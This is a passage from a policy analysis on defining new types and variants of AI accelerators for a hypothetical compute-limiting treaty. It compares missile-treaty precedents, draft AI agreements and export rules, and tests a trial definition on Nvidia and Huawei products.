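A laboratory can sometimes identify an old die. Notebookcheck reports that the die in one 910C matched a die that analysts had examined in October 2024, and was not a more recent one. But the analysts needed that earlier sample for comparison.

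Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory as well as dies. Epoch AI estimates that leftover stocks from Samsung, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could supply about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Notebookcheck mentions reports that Huawei has obtained memory by removing it from loosely assembled products, which would exploit the American exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. A declared package therefore isn't necessarily permanent, so the parties might want to track memory stacks to check how many dies a state can use.

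### The Ascend 950PR and 950DT

Huawei's next accelerators, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, have the same compute silicon but different memory. In his 2025 speech, Xu said that both would use "the same Ascend 950 Die", but Epoch AI counts two dies of about 400 square millimeters in each package. Xu may have meant the die's design rather than the number of dies, but a treaty declaration would have to make clear which it meant.

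The 950PR is for work that needs a lot of arithmetic, such as processing a long prompt before a language model starts to answer. The 950DT is for training and for generating the answer, which needs faster memory. Huawei launched the 950PR commercially in March 2026 (DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*, 2026) and scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026.

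| | 950PR as announced | 950PR on the Atlas 350 card | 950DT as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 1,000 | no figure | 1,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 112 | 144 |
| Memory speed (GB/s) | 1,600 | 1,400 | 4,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT are one type by die design or computing rate, each counting as half an H100, but they are clearly two types by memory speed. The 950DT's memory is almost three times as fast as the memory in the 950PR on sale, a much bigger gap than between the H100 and the H200. For a program that does 20 operations per byte, the roofline formula gives 28 trillion operations per second for the 950PR and 80 trillion for the 950DT.

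The 950PR also shows why a declaration should wait for the finished product. TrendForce cites a report that the Atlas 350, the card Huawei sells with the 950PR, has 112 gigabytes of memory running at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Both figures are 12.5 percent below those announced. If the parties had set the baseline from the announcement and allowed a five percent difference, the finished product would have counted as a new type from the start. The 950DT could have the same problem, since Epoch AI expects the first units to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the announced 144.

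Huawei apparently chose this split because fast memory was scarce. According to Epoch AI, it could use cheaper, slower memory for the 950PR and save faster memory for the 950DT. A state in the same position could store its spare 950 dies and decide later which accelerator to make. If the treaty's valuation depended on memory speed, those dies would have no final value until the state packaged them. A cautious rule would count each stored die at the value of the best product that uses it, then reduce that value once inspectors had seen the slower memory.

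### Wafer-scale processors

The American company Cerebras makes a processor from most of a wafer. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimeters, almost 57 times the area of an H100 die. The factory cannot print a processor this large in one exposure, so it repeats a smaller pattern dozens of times and adds wiring across the gaps where it would normally cut the wafer.

The WSE-3 is one piece of silicon cut from one wafer, so it is one die under the usual definition. A cap of 100,000 dies would therefore allow 100,000 of these processors, with as much silicon as 5.7 million H100 dies. A cap of 100,000 packages would allow the same number if each processor's housing counted as a package. A cap on silicon area equal to that of 100,000 H100 dies would allow only about 1,760 of them.

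The parties could try to fix the die rule by counting each exposed pattern as a die, but a maker could then change the count by using smaller or larger patterns. They could also set a maximum area per unit and count anything bigger as several units, which is in effect a limit on area.

The area rule has a weakness here too, because Cerebras uses part of the wafer for memory. The WSE-3 stores 44 gigabytes on the silicon itself, while an H100 keeps most of its data in separate memory stacks, which an area limit on compute dies would not count. The same problem arises at the scale of an ordinary die with Nvidia's LP30, a processor that the startup Groq designed to generate text quickly. SemiAnalysis writes that the die is close to the maximum size, but that memory takes up much of it and matrix arithmetic circuits very little. The LP30 performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about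 60 percent of the H100's rate from a die of similar size.

### What each unit rewards

Counting packages is the easiest method for inspectors, who can see and number each finished package. Makers also report their sales in packages. But a cap on packages gives states an incentive to put more silicon into each one, and the amount that fits is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the area of the largest single exposure in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. A state with access to that technology could more than double the silicon in each accelerator without using more of its allowance.

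Under a cap on dies, the parties would gain no extra allowance by combining several in one package, and they could check compliance against a foundry's output. But the cap also rewards making each die as large as a factory can. This would hurt Huawei most, since it has moved to smaller dies to raise its yield, and AMD's designs would be greatly overcounted.

Dies will also become harder to count as makers start to stack them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack two or more layers of compute silicon in its Feynman generation in 2028, and Huawei to do so in its Ascend line in 2030. If a factory bonds two wafers together and then cuts them, each piece could count as one die or two. A rule based on area would likewise have to specify whether to count every layer or only the footprint.

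Silicon area does not depend on how a maker cuts or combines the dies, and a foundry can calculate it without knowing what the circuits do. But limiting area favors the state with the best factories. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's process for Rubin fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimeter, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million. China would therefore have good reason to reject a treaty that allowed both sides the same area. The parties could correct for the difference, but they would have to update the correction for every new process.

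Performance is closest to what such a treaty would try to limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, or one to 26. Counting units would hide most of that difference. But a performance cap creates an incentive to improve anything its formula leaves out, and Epoch AI cautions that its measure ignores memory, software and the connections between chips.

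Makers increasingly describe their products in units much larger than a package. Nvidia writes that its Rubin platform treats the data center "as the unit of compute", and Xu called a system of thousands of accelerators "a single logical machine". Such units suit customers, who care about the performance of the whole system, but they would be useless in a cap because a state could add accelerators to a system without raising the count. The parties could still count by rack to save time if the declaration gave the number of packages per rack and compute dies per package. They could then open a random sample to check both numbers.

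## How draft AI agreements define the chips they limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that measures accelerators by performance instead of counting dies or packages. A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote it to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and monitors most of the hardware.

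Draft agreements to limit AI chips are recent. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* noted that few people had tried to write concrete proposals.

### Which chips count

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". The definition covers graphics processors and other accelerators, and hardware designed for another purpose may also count if its owner can effectively use it for AI. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex that the parties would still have to write.

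The first part of this definition depends on what the designer intended, and the second on what the owner can do with the chip. A gaming card might fail the first test and pass the second. The proposal states that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and it tries to avoid needing one. The coalition would monitor any group of chips that could train or run AI models and has a total capacity above a threshold.

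That works for clusters, but the draft also has rules for individual chips. A party must give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips and wait for approval. Read literally, this would cover the sale of a single gaming card if the card is an AI chip. The commentary on the draft suggests that the rule is mainly meant to help governments monitor sales above the performance of one H100, but the article sets no such minimum.

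*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by RAND researchers, defines an AI chip by its function, as one that efficiently carries out the computations for developing or running AI, such as an H100. It doesn't specify how efficient the chip has to be, and it lists older A100s, gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 and general-purpose processors with AI modules as possible edge cases. Its glossary uses "accelerator" only for the board that holds the chip and its memory. By that definition, the H100 and the H200 are arguably different accelerators with the same chip, so a treaty that limited "chips" might not cover the H200's memory upgrade.

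*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines "chips" even more broadly, as all computing hardware specialized for AI. That is enough for a study of verification methods, but customs officers could not use it to decide whether a particular card needs a permit.

### Sixteen chips or thousands

The main hardware limit in the MIRI draft applies to clusters. Each party must declare every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. Two servers with eight H100s each are at the limit, and adding a third in the same building exceeds it. Chips in different places also count together if the machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second or work on the same task. The limit was still 16 H100s in MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026).

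A state could own any number of accelerators as long as they were in monitored facilities. However, the coalition's Executive Council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The draft doesn't specify a unit for that production limit. If the council counted only the number of chips, makers would again have a reason to put more silicon into each package.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly because a cluster that size would take a long time to complete a large training run. Their draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about two years to perform that many. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would exceed the limit by accident.

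The low threshold makes enforcement harder. The authors expect that governments could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Baker and colleagues set a much higher threshold of thousands of high-end AI chips used for several months. They calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s in 8-bit integer arithmetic, so about 48 of these cards would reach the MIRI limit. To verify rules at that scale, inspectors would have to make sure nobody was secretly assembling consumer hardware.

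But a high threshold may miss too much. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, the rules would also have to cover small data centers. Baker and colleagues partly address this by adding up all the chips one entity controls, wherever they are. Their definition covers a scattered cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the chips and show that they have the same owner.

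### Calculating H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 module. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. TPP is the export-control measure that multiplies the computing rate by the bit length, so the conversion is:

**H100-equivalents = TPP ÷ 15,824**

At 16 bits, this is the same as dividing the computing rate by 989, but the answer can change at lower precision. The table uses Nvidia's figures for the B200 and B300 on eight-accelerator boards, without the gain from skipping zeros.

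| | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| TPP at 16 bits | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| **H100-equivalents at 16 bits** | **2.3** | **2.3** |
| 4-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| **H100-equivalents at 4 bits** | **2.3** | **3.4** |

The B200 gets the same value whether the formula uses its 16-bit or 4-bit speed, because it does four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones and the formula gives each 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight. The B300 does six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its value rises by half when the formula uses its 4-bit speed.

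The draft joins the two versions of the unit with "or" and doesn't specify the number format to use for TPP. A state with 100,000 B300s could therefore report 228,000 H100-equivalents, while its rival could insist the figure was 341,000. The American export rules avoid this ambiguity by using the format with the highest TPP.

Scher and colleagues count operations differently when they measure a training run. They use either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so a 4-bit operation counts in full. This creates a mismatch between their limits on chips and on training. Four B300s count as fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, but if a developer could train a model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic, the four chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 14 months at half their peak speed, compared with two years for sixteen H100s.

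The definition of an H100-equivalent has changed slightly between drafts. An earlier wording, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the H100 a rate of 990 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 15,840. These figures differ from the later ones by only a tenth of a percent, but under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents that would amount to about 100 accelerators. The parties would have to name the reference product and also agree on its performance figure.

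#### The memory test

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than operations per second. MIRI nevertheless added a memory limit in April 2026 to make it harder to train a model across many small, unregistered sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the coalition would now also monitor any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen 80-gigabyte H100s.

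The two tests give very different limits for some products. The table shows how many accelerators an owner could keep in one unmonitored cluster.

| Product | Limit by computing rate | Limit by memory | Limit under both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H100 NVL | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| H200 SXM | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The memory test affects the H20 most. Someone could have kept 106 H20s without reporting them under the old definition, but only 13 under the new one.

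An inspector would also need to know which variant of the H100 an owner had. Sixteen SXM modules are within the limit, but sixteen NVL cards exceed it because each has 94 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The draft has no category for variants, even though whether an owner has to declare a cluster can depend on which variant it contains.

### How a new model enters the register

Under the MIRI draft, each party has 120 days to submit a register of its covered clusters, and must then update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers where available. Broken chips count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction. Owners may not salvage parts without permission, which would prevent anyone from quietly removing memory stacks to use in new accelerators.

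Scher and colleagues do not define "type", and their articles contain no rule on variants, steppings or other revisions. After a maker repaired a mask or shipped the same die with more memory, the register would need a new entry only if someone decided the product was now a different type.

The coalition would know about new chips because its monitors would follow production from the manufacture of the logic dies and memory through testing and packaging, until the finished chips were in a declared cluster. That is closer supervision than missile makers accepted under New START. But unlike New START, the draft doesn't require the owner to exhibit a new model, and it doesn't assign anyone to measure the chip's TPP. The parties could use the maker's datasheet, the coalition's own tests or a negotiated figure, and these might differ.

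The coalition's technical body could also restrict the speed, memory bandwidth or number formats of chips in monitored facilities. The draft does not specify whether a restricted chip still counts at its full H100-equivalent value. If inspectors locked a B300 to 16-bit arithmetic, its owner could reasonably ask for it to count as 2.3 H100-equivalents instead of 3.4. The other side could answer that the restriction might not last if the owner left the agreement.

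Baker and colleagues propose that organizations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. They describe a registry of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary. Without one, an inspector could still check a declared total, but would find it harder to notice that the same accelerators had appeared in two places or under two names.

### Whether a performance cap makes types unnecessary

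If a treaty limited each state's total performance, the parties might not need to decide whether a product was new. Each H200 or B300 would add its performance to the total. States would not need a quota of new types, and makers could change their products as often as they liked.

Baker and colleagues point out that such a cap would also be simpler to verify than rules on how states use their chips. States would declare their hardware, and inspectors would look for large undeclared clusters without needing to know what the chips were doing. The study also finds that estimating a chip's theoretical performance doesn't seem to require much new research.

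Another advantage of a cap on total performance is that small errors have small effects. Under SALT II's five percent rule, a slight misjudgment could make a legal missile look like a violation. Under a total cap, inspectors who misjudged an accelerator's performance by five percent would misjudge its contribution to the total by the same percentage. The SS-25 dispute would have been less bitter if the two governments had been arguing only about how much of an allowance the missile used.

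The parties would still need a conversion table that gives each model a value in H100-equivalents. Suppose the table lists the B200 at 2.3, and the maker then ships an improved version under the same name that is ten percent faster. If the old value still applies, a state with 100,000 of the improved accelerators reports about 23,000 H100-equivalents too few. To prevent this, the parties need a rule for when a changed product gets its own row in the table, which is in effect a rule for defining new types.

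This rule could be more relaxed than a missile treaty's. The parties could accept a tolerance of, say, five percent, because it would never hide more than about five percent of the total. They could not do the same if they also wanted to restrict new types of chips, because a product just over the threshold would then be a violation.

The parties would also argue about the formula. A state that owned many H20s would want the table to ignore memory, and its rival would want it counted. They would probably have this argument before signing the treaty, but a new product like the B300 could reopen it.

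The MIRI draft also needs a test for novelty to apply Article VIII, which restricts research on the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" because better chips would make secret data centers smaller and easier to hide. A division of the technical body would decide which projects the parties had to monitor and which they had to prohibit. In effect, the article limits new types, as SALT II did, but it has no baseline, list of characteristics or percentage.

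The change from the B200 to the B300 would be hard to classify under this article, because performance improved in only some number formats. A strict official might even object to the Blackwell mask change, because it raised the yield and the article also restricts advances in chip fabrication.

### Fixed numbers and expert bodies

Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits as a way to prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. One of their examples, the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, is weak support because the two sides still argued over how large the Soviet explosions were. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would be equally clear, but the parties could still disagree about the TPP of a chip that only its owner had tested.

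The usual objection to a fixed number is that it goes out of date. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing by today's leading chips because consumers may own equally powerful hardware in a few years. They also worry that readers would take a precise figure to mean that the exact quantity matters, when a slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time. They would leave exact thresholds to policymakers, who could update them as they learn more.

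Better algorithms could make a threshold obsolete even if the hardware stayed the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same margin of safety, which would soon affect ordinary computer owners. They propose restricting research on algorithms to slow this trend, but still expect that the limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight.

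Under the draft agreement, a Coalition Technical Body revises the definitions. Its Director-General proposes changes, and the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, oversees them. Either country can veto a change. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a definition alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The veto limits the experts' power because a state that benefits from an outdated definition can block changes to it. For instance, if Chinese companies owned most of the accelerators that the formula undervalued, China would have little reason to accept a correction. The veto also protects each side from a technical body that it thinks the other controls, and either government seems unlikely to join without one.

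The Director-General's emergency power covers the limits on training runs, the size of covered clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of an AI chip or an H100-equivalent. If a new accelerator's H100-equivalent value turned out to be far too low, the Director-General could immediately lower the cluster limit for everyone but could not immediately correct that value.

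Other countries would have even less influence. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect once the Executive Council agreed, without their consent. All parties would meet to review the agreement every three years, which is slow for an industry that was sampling the H100's successor little more than two years after announcing the H100. Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter. They also warn that if changes were too easy, overzealous officials could burden the public with restrictions that achieve little.

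A general formula reduces the damage from a deadlock because a new accelerator would count even if the parties had not yet agreed to list it, as with tanks under the CFE Treaty. An inspector can weigh a tank and measure its gun, but a state could dispute both whether its new product was an AI chip and how fast it ran. The draft doesn't give a disputed chip a provisional value, so the owner could gain from a long dispute.

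## A trial definition of new type and variant, tested on real accelerators

The draft AI agreements use measures of performance but don't define types, and the missile treaties define types by features that accelerators lack. A definition for accelerators has to draw on both, and on the treaties and export rules written in the years between them.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | Purpose of the definition | What it measured | Who held the data | Tempting misdeclaration | How the dispute ended |
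|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II and the SS-25 | allow one new missile per side | stages, propellant, size, weights | the owner, in secret | new as old | no proof; START gave the missile its own entry |
| START, New START and the RS-24 | attribute warheads to each type | similar features, then mainly size | both sides, after exchanges and exhibitions | old as new | New START listed the missile as existing |
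| CFE Treaty | decide which vehicles count | weight, gun, agreed names | the owner, who shared it | counted vehicle as exempt | still open in 2011 |
| US export thresholds | decide which chips need a license | computing rate, links, density, later memory | the maker, partly in public | none needed; makers designed below the limit | the government changed the rules |
| H100 family and die revisions | sort products that share a die | die design, computing rate, memory | the maker | either way, depending on the formula | no treaty yet |
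| Packages with several dies | choose a unit to count | packages, dies, area or performance | makers and foundries | several units as one | no agreed count |
| Draft AI agreements | limit clusters of chips | computing rate and memory | owners and an international body | fast chip as slow | untested |

The purpose of each definition determined how a state would want to cheat. SALT II restricted new types, so a state gained by calling a new missile an existing type, while START attributed a set number of warheads to each type, so a state could gain by calling an existing type new. An accelerator treaty that both limited new types and gave each type a fixed value would create both incentives.

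Each missile dispute ended when the two governments negotiated another treaty and listed the missile there under its own name, without a finding about the missile itself. This took eight years for the SS-25 and almost three for the RS-24, and an accelerator might be out of production by then.

### Where accelerators differ from missiles

A state has to fly a new missile before it can rely on it, and other states can watch the flight. Both SALT II and START used flights to mark when a missile's characteristics became final or its exemption ran out. Engineers test accelerators indoors, out of sight of anyone outside the company, so a treaty would need to create an event to replace the flight test, such as an exhibition. Inspectors could run the same accelerator many times, which would be one advantage over a flight test.

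New accelerators also appear faster than new missiles. The RS-24 first flew in 2007, and Russia did not have to exhibit it to American inspectors until 2011. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and was shipping Rubin, two generations later, by November 2026. If each new product took four years to classify, the register would always be about two generations behind.

Governments owned their missile data and could share it if they wanted to, but accelerator data belongs to companies that have competitors and contracts. In its 2025 rule on foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that a contract could bar a foundry from analyzing its customer's design file. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, states that such an agreement must specify which chip types to track, but it does not analyze commercial and legal obstacles. Those obstacles could be serious,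 since a chipmaker may reasonably fear that inspectors will pass its designs to a rival.

On the other hand, a government can buy a commercial accelerator such as the H200 to use as a reference, whereas American officials could not buy an SS-13 to weigh. Data centers in rival countries may contain the same product. This is a big advantage for establishing a baseline, though it doesn't help with chips that a state makes only for itself.

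### How closely inspectors can measure an accelerator

Two accelerators of the same model do not run at exactly the same speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured older Nvidia and AMD products at five large American computing centers, covering more than 90 percent of the units there. Excluding outliers, the typical range within a center for matrix multiplication was 7 to 9 percent of the median. Some outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median. The range was 22 percent for training an image-recognition model, but only 1 percent for a program limited by memory speed.

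The cause is partly manufacturing. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences change the clock speed a die can reach and the current it leaks. Each accelerator then adjusts its clock to stay within its power limit. Sinha and colleagues found that one group of accelerators with a maximum setting of 1,530 megahertz ran at 1,300 to 1,440 megahertz. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that this variability is getting worse as transistors shrink.

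Newer products show similar differences. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the sustained clock speeds of two H100 servers differed by 3.8 percent. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found that results varied by 2 to 4 percent when they repeated a test on the same machine. Their two B300 servers differed by at most 1.1 percent on image models, but their two B200 servers differed by as much as 14 percent.

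If a treaty applied SALT II's five percent threshold to the measured speed of single accelerators, inspectors would often classify identical products as "new types". Differences in software could mislead them even more. One of the two B300 servers took 2.1 times as long as the other to begin answering a prompt, and Zand and colleagues traced the gap to a development version of the program that ran the language model.

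An owner could also influence the result deliberately by changing the power limit. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that each 100-watt step in the limit between 500 and 700 watts changed the speed of matrix arithmetic on H100s and H200s by about 10 percent. Power draw also differed by up to 100 watts between random and constant test data. An inspection protocol would therefore have to specify the power limit, the software and the data.

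It would be better to calculate the computing rate than to measure it. The Bureau of Industry and Security already does this in its export rules, which define TPP by a chip's theoretical peak. An accelerator's theoretical peak is the number of working computing blocks, times the operations each can do per clock cycle, times the clock speed. Inspectors would check these three numbers and use benchmarks to confirm that no unit ran faster than its declared peak.

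Testing many units would make the benchmarks more useful. If the speeds of individual accelerators have a standard deviation of 3 percent, the average of 30 randomly chosen units is accurate to within about 1.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That calculation covers only random differences, so the inspectors' average would still be too low if the owner had slowed down every machine.

Die area should be much easier to measure. An 814-square-millimeter die is about 28.5 millimeters on each side if it is square, and an error of 0.1 millimeters per side would change the area by 0.7 percent. Transistor counts are less precise, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that a factory's estimate from die area may be far above the true number.

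A more mundane problem is that memory capacity can be reported in different units. Nvidia advertises the B200 with 192 gigabytes, but Zand and colleagues report that its software shows 179. The figures differ only because the software uses a unit that is 7.4 percent larger. Under a treaty with a five percent limit, that difference would be enough to make the B200 count as a new type if the parties didn't specify the unit.

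### The definition

The definition below is only an illustration, and its numbers are placeholders. It assumes a treaty that caps total performance, allows new types, and gives every type and variant its own value in H100-equivalents.

1. The unit is the package, meaning one sealed unit with at least one compute die and any memory inside it. A compute die is a die that does matrix arithmetic. Owners also declare unpackaged compute dies, and each counts at the value per die of the best declared product that uses it.
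2. For each product, the maker declares the number, area and manufacturing process of the compute dies, along with four values: TPP, memory speed, memory capacity, and the speed of links to other packages. The maker calculates TPP for the number format that gives the highest result, without the gain from skipping zeros, at the highest clock speed at which it sells the design. It may leave out only circuits that it has permanently disabled.
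3. A product is a new type if its compute die differs from the die of every declared type in at least one of these respects: the manufacturing process; the area, by more than 2 percent; or the peak rate in any number format with all circuits working, by an increase of more than 10 percent.
4. Any other product is a variant if it differs from the type's baseline, and from each variant already declared, in the number of compute dies or by more than 10 percent in any of the four values. Inspectors must be able to identify it with an agreed test.
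5. The parties measure the baseline at an exhibition of the type's first product. The baseline stays fixed, even after the owner retires that product.
6. A party may keep up to 256 prototype packages of a new type outside the cap for twelve months. It may do so for two types at a time and must number each package.
7. An undeclared package with more than 30 billion transistors counts at the highest value of any declared product until its owner satisfies the other parties that it should count for less.
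8. A maker gives 30 days' notice before it ships dies made with changed masks, and provides samples from before and after the change. The revised die stays in its type unless it meets a test in clause 3.
9. A joint technical commission settles disputes and can add parameters by agreement. Until it reaches a decision, a disputed product counts at the highest value that any party has supported with a measurement.

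Clause 1 includes memory so that the definition covers upgrades like the H200's. The 10 percent limits are larger than the usual error of a careful test. Clause 3 starts with process and area because a factory can check them without trusting the designer.

Clause 2 uses the highest clock speed, following a drafting practice in START. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions* repeatedly refers to weapons of a type "any one of which" has a certain capability, so one capable item determined the status of every item of its type. Similarly, an owner of slow H100 cards would have to count them at the speed of the fast ones, excluding any permanently disabled circuits.

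Clause 7 also has a precedent in START. A bomber whose area seen from above exceeded 310 square meters counted as a heavy bomber even if its owner had not declared it one. To exempt it, the owner had to convince the other side that it lacked both the range and the missiles of a heavy bomber. Many ordinary processors have more than 30 billion transistors, so the parties would need a list of exempt products, like the CFE Treaty's list of look-alikes.

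The prototype exemption is deliberately small. Two sets of 256 packages, each counted at the B300's value of 3.8 H100-equivalents, would add about 1,950 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of a 100,000 cap.

### Six pairs of products

| Change | Verdict | Deciding clause | Does the verdict look right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | variant | 4: memory speed up 43% | yes |
| H100 to H20 | variant | 4: TPP down 85% | no, if a type should contain similar products |
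| B200 before and after the mask change | same type, no variant | 8: no test in clause 3 met | yes, if Nvidia's account is accurate |
| B200 to B300 | new type | 3: 4-bit rate up 50% | doubtful |
| Ascend 910B to 910C | variant | 4: two dies instead of one | yes, but not if the foundry changes too |
| Blackwell to Rubin | new type | 3: different manufacturing process | yes |

#### H100 to H200

The H200 is a variant of the H100 because it has the same die but faster memory. The parties can record it separately without treating its die as new.

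In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, the H100 slightly outperformed the H200 at matrix arithmetic under the same power limit, because the H200's memory used more of the power. A benchmark alone could therefore have ranked the H200 below the H100, even though both have the same TPP under clause 2.

Under this definition, the parties would still have to agree on how much weight to give memory speed in the conversion to H100-equivalents, which would determine how much more an H200 counts than an H100.

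#### H100 to H20

Clause 4 puts the H20 in the same type as the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing rate. This does little harm because each variant has its own value. Under START it would have been wrong, because a variant inherited its type's warhead count. The parties could call types "die families" to avoid implying that all members perform alike.

The H20's TPP is harder to determine than its type. Nvidia has not published how many of the H20's computing blocks work. If the company permanently disabled most of the H100's arithmetic circuits, the H20's TPP is 2,368. If it used a firmware limit instead, the H20's TPP under clause 2 would be much higher, perhaps as high as the H100's. Inspectors would need Nvidia's help to find out which method it used.

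Better software also helps the two products by different amounts. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) describes a method that reduces the time accelerators spend waiting for one another during training. The method helped much less on 16 H20s than on A800s, mainly because the H20 computes more slowly and has faster links. A new training method can therefore change how much work one variant does relative to another without changing their declared values.

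#### The Blackwell mask change

The repaired Blackwell die stays in its type because Nvidia reported no change in function. The maker would only have to give notice and provide samples.

This verdict depends on those samples, because without them the parties would have to take Nvidia's word that the process, area and peak rates had not changed. Nvidia might object that a rival could learn about its manufacturing problems by comparing the two dies. The commission could reduce that risk by testing the samples in a laboratory and reporting only whether the revised die passed.

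#### B200 to B300

The two models share a manufacturing process and a transistor count, so the B300 is a new type under clause 3 only because its 4-bit arithmetic is 50 percent faster, measured without skipping zeros.

An owner could reasonably complain about this verdict. Zand and colleagues found that the B200 was 24 to 27 percent faster than the B300 at running a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The B300 was also 5.6 times slower on one image-recognition model, though 21 percent faster on another. Yet each B300 counts for 50 percent more than a B200 by TPP, so a state could use more of its allowance and get less work done.

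Some of this gap may disappear as the software improves. Zand and colleagues suspect that Nvidia had not yet tuned its image-processing software for the B300, but they could not rule out delays in sending work to the chip as a cause. START involved a similar choice between counting what a missile had done and what it could do. Under the US State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol*, the owner of a new type had to demonstrate a throw-weight at least as high as the calculated maximum for a set distance. It seems safer to count the B300 by its potential as well, even if that is unfair to early buyers.

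#### Ascend 910B to 910C

The 910C is a variant if Huawei makes it from two 910B dies. It would get its own value, about twice the 910B's, so Huawei would gain nothing by moving dies from one product to the other.

Clause 3 would wrongly put two equally fast 910Cs in different types if one had dies from TSMC and the other from SMIC. This would be a nuisance under the trial definition but a serious problem under a treaty with a quota on new types, because a country could use up part of its quota just by moving production home. The parties could fix this by treating a change of process as a variant if the new die's peak rates stay within 10 percent of the baseline, but they would then need to check those rates before accepting the declaration.

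#### Blackwell to Rubin

Rubin is a new type because TSMC makes it with a denser process than Blackwell, so the parties would not need to compare performance. If they did, they could get the wrong answer by picking the wrong number format. Rubin's hardware does about 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, 11 percent fewer than the roughly 37 trillion of the B200, the Nvidia accelerator it succeeds.

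### Ways around the definition

#### Many small steps

If each product is compared only with the one before it, a maker can improve an accelerator without limit by keeping each change below the threshold. With a threshold of 5 percent, for example, ten successive changes of 4.9 percent would raise performance by 61 percent (1.049¹⁰ = 1.61). With a threshold of 10 percent, five successive changes of 9.9 percent would raise it by 60 percent.

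Clause 5 prevents this by keeping the baseline fixed. Two steps of 4.9 percent compound to 10.04 percent, so the maker would have to declare a variant after the second. The parties must therefore preserve old measurements, and preferably old samples, for as long as the treaty lasts. They must also accept that a trivial last step can push a product over the threshold, as Russia may have intended with the RS-24. That matters less when a new entry doesn't bring a lower value.

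#### Stopping just short of a threshold

A maker could sell an accelerator that is 9.9 percent faster than the baseline without declaring a variant. A state with 100,000 of them would hide performance equal to that of 9,900 baseline units.

Makers would probably do this routinely, since Nvidia's later products for China came within 2 percent of the export rules' limits on TPP. Treaty drafters should plan for designers using all of any tolerance.

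Foundries may see the same behavior in their orders. In 2023 the US government told them to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security later described how a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a package that exceeded the performance limits.

The best fix is to count every product at its own calculated value and use the 10 percent threshold only to decide whether it needs a separate entry and a full inspection. A product 9.9 percent above the baseline would then count as 1.099 instead of 1. This would create more paperwork, and the parties would sometimes argue over differences of one or two percent that no benchmark could settle.

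#### Choosing a favorable baseline

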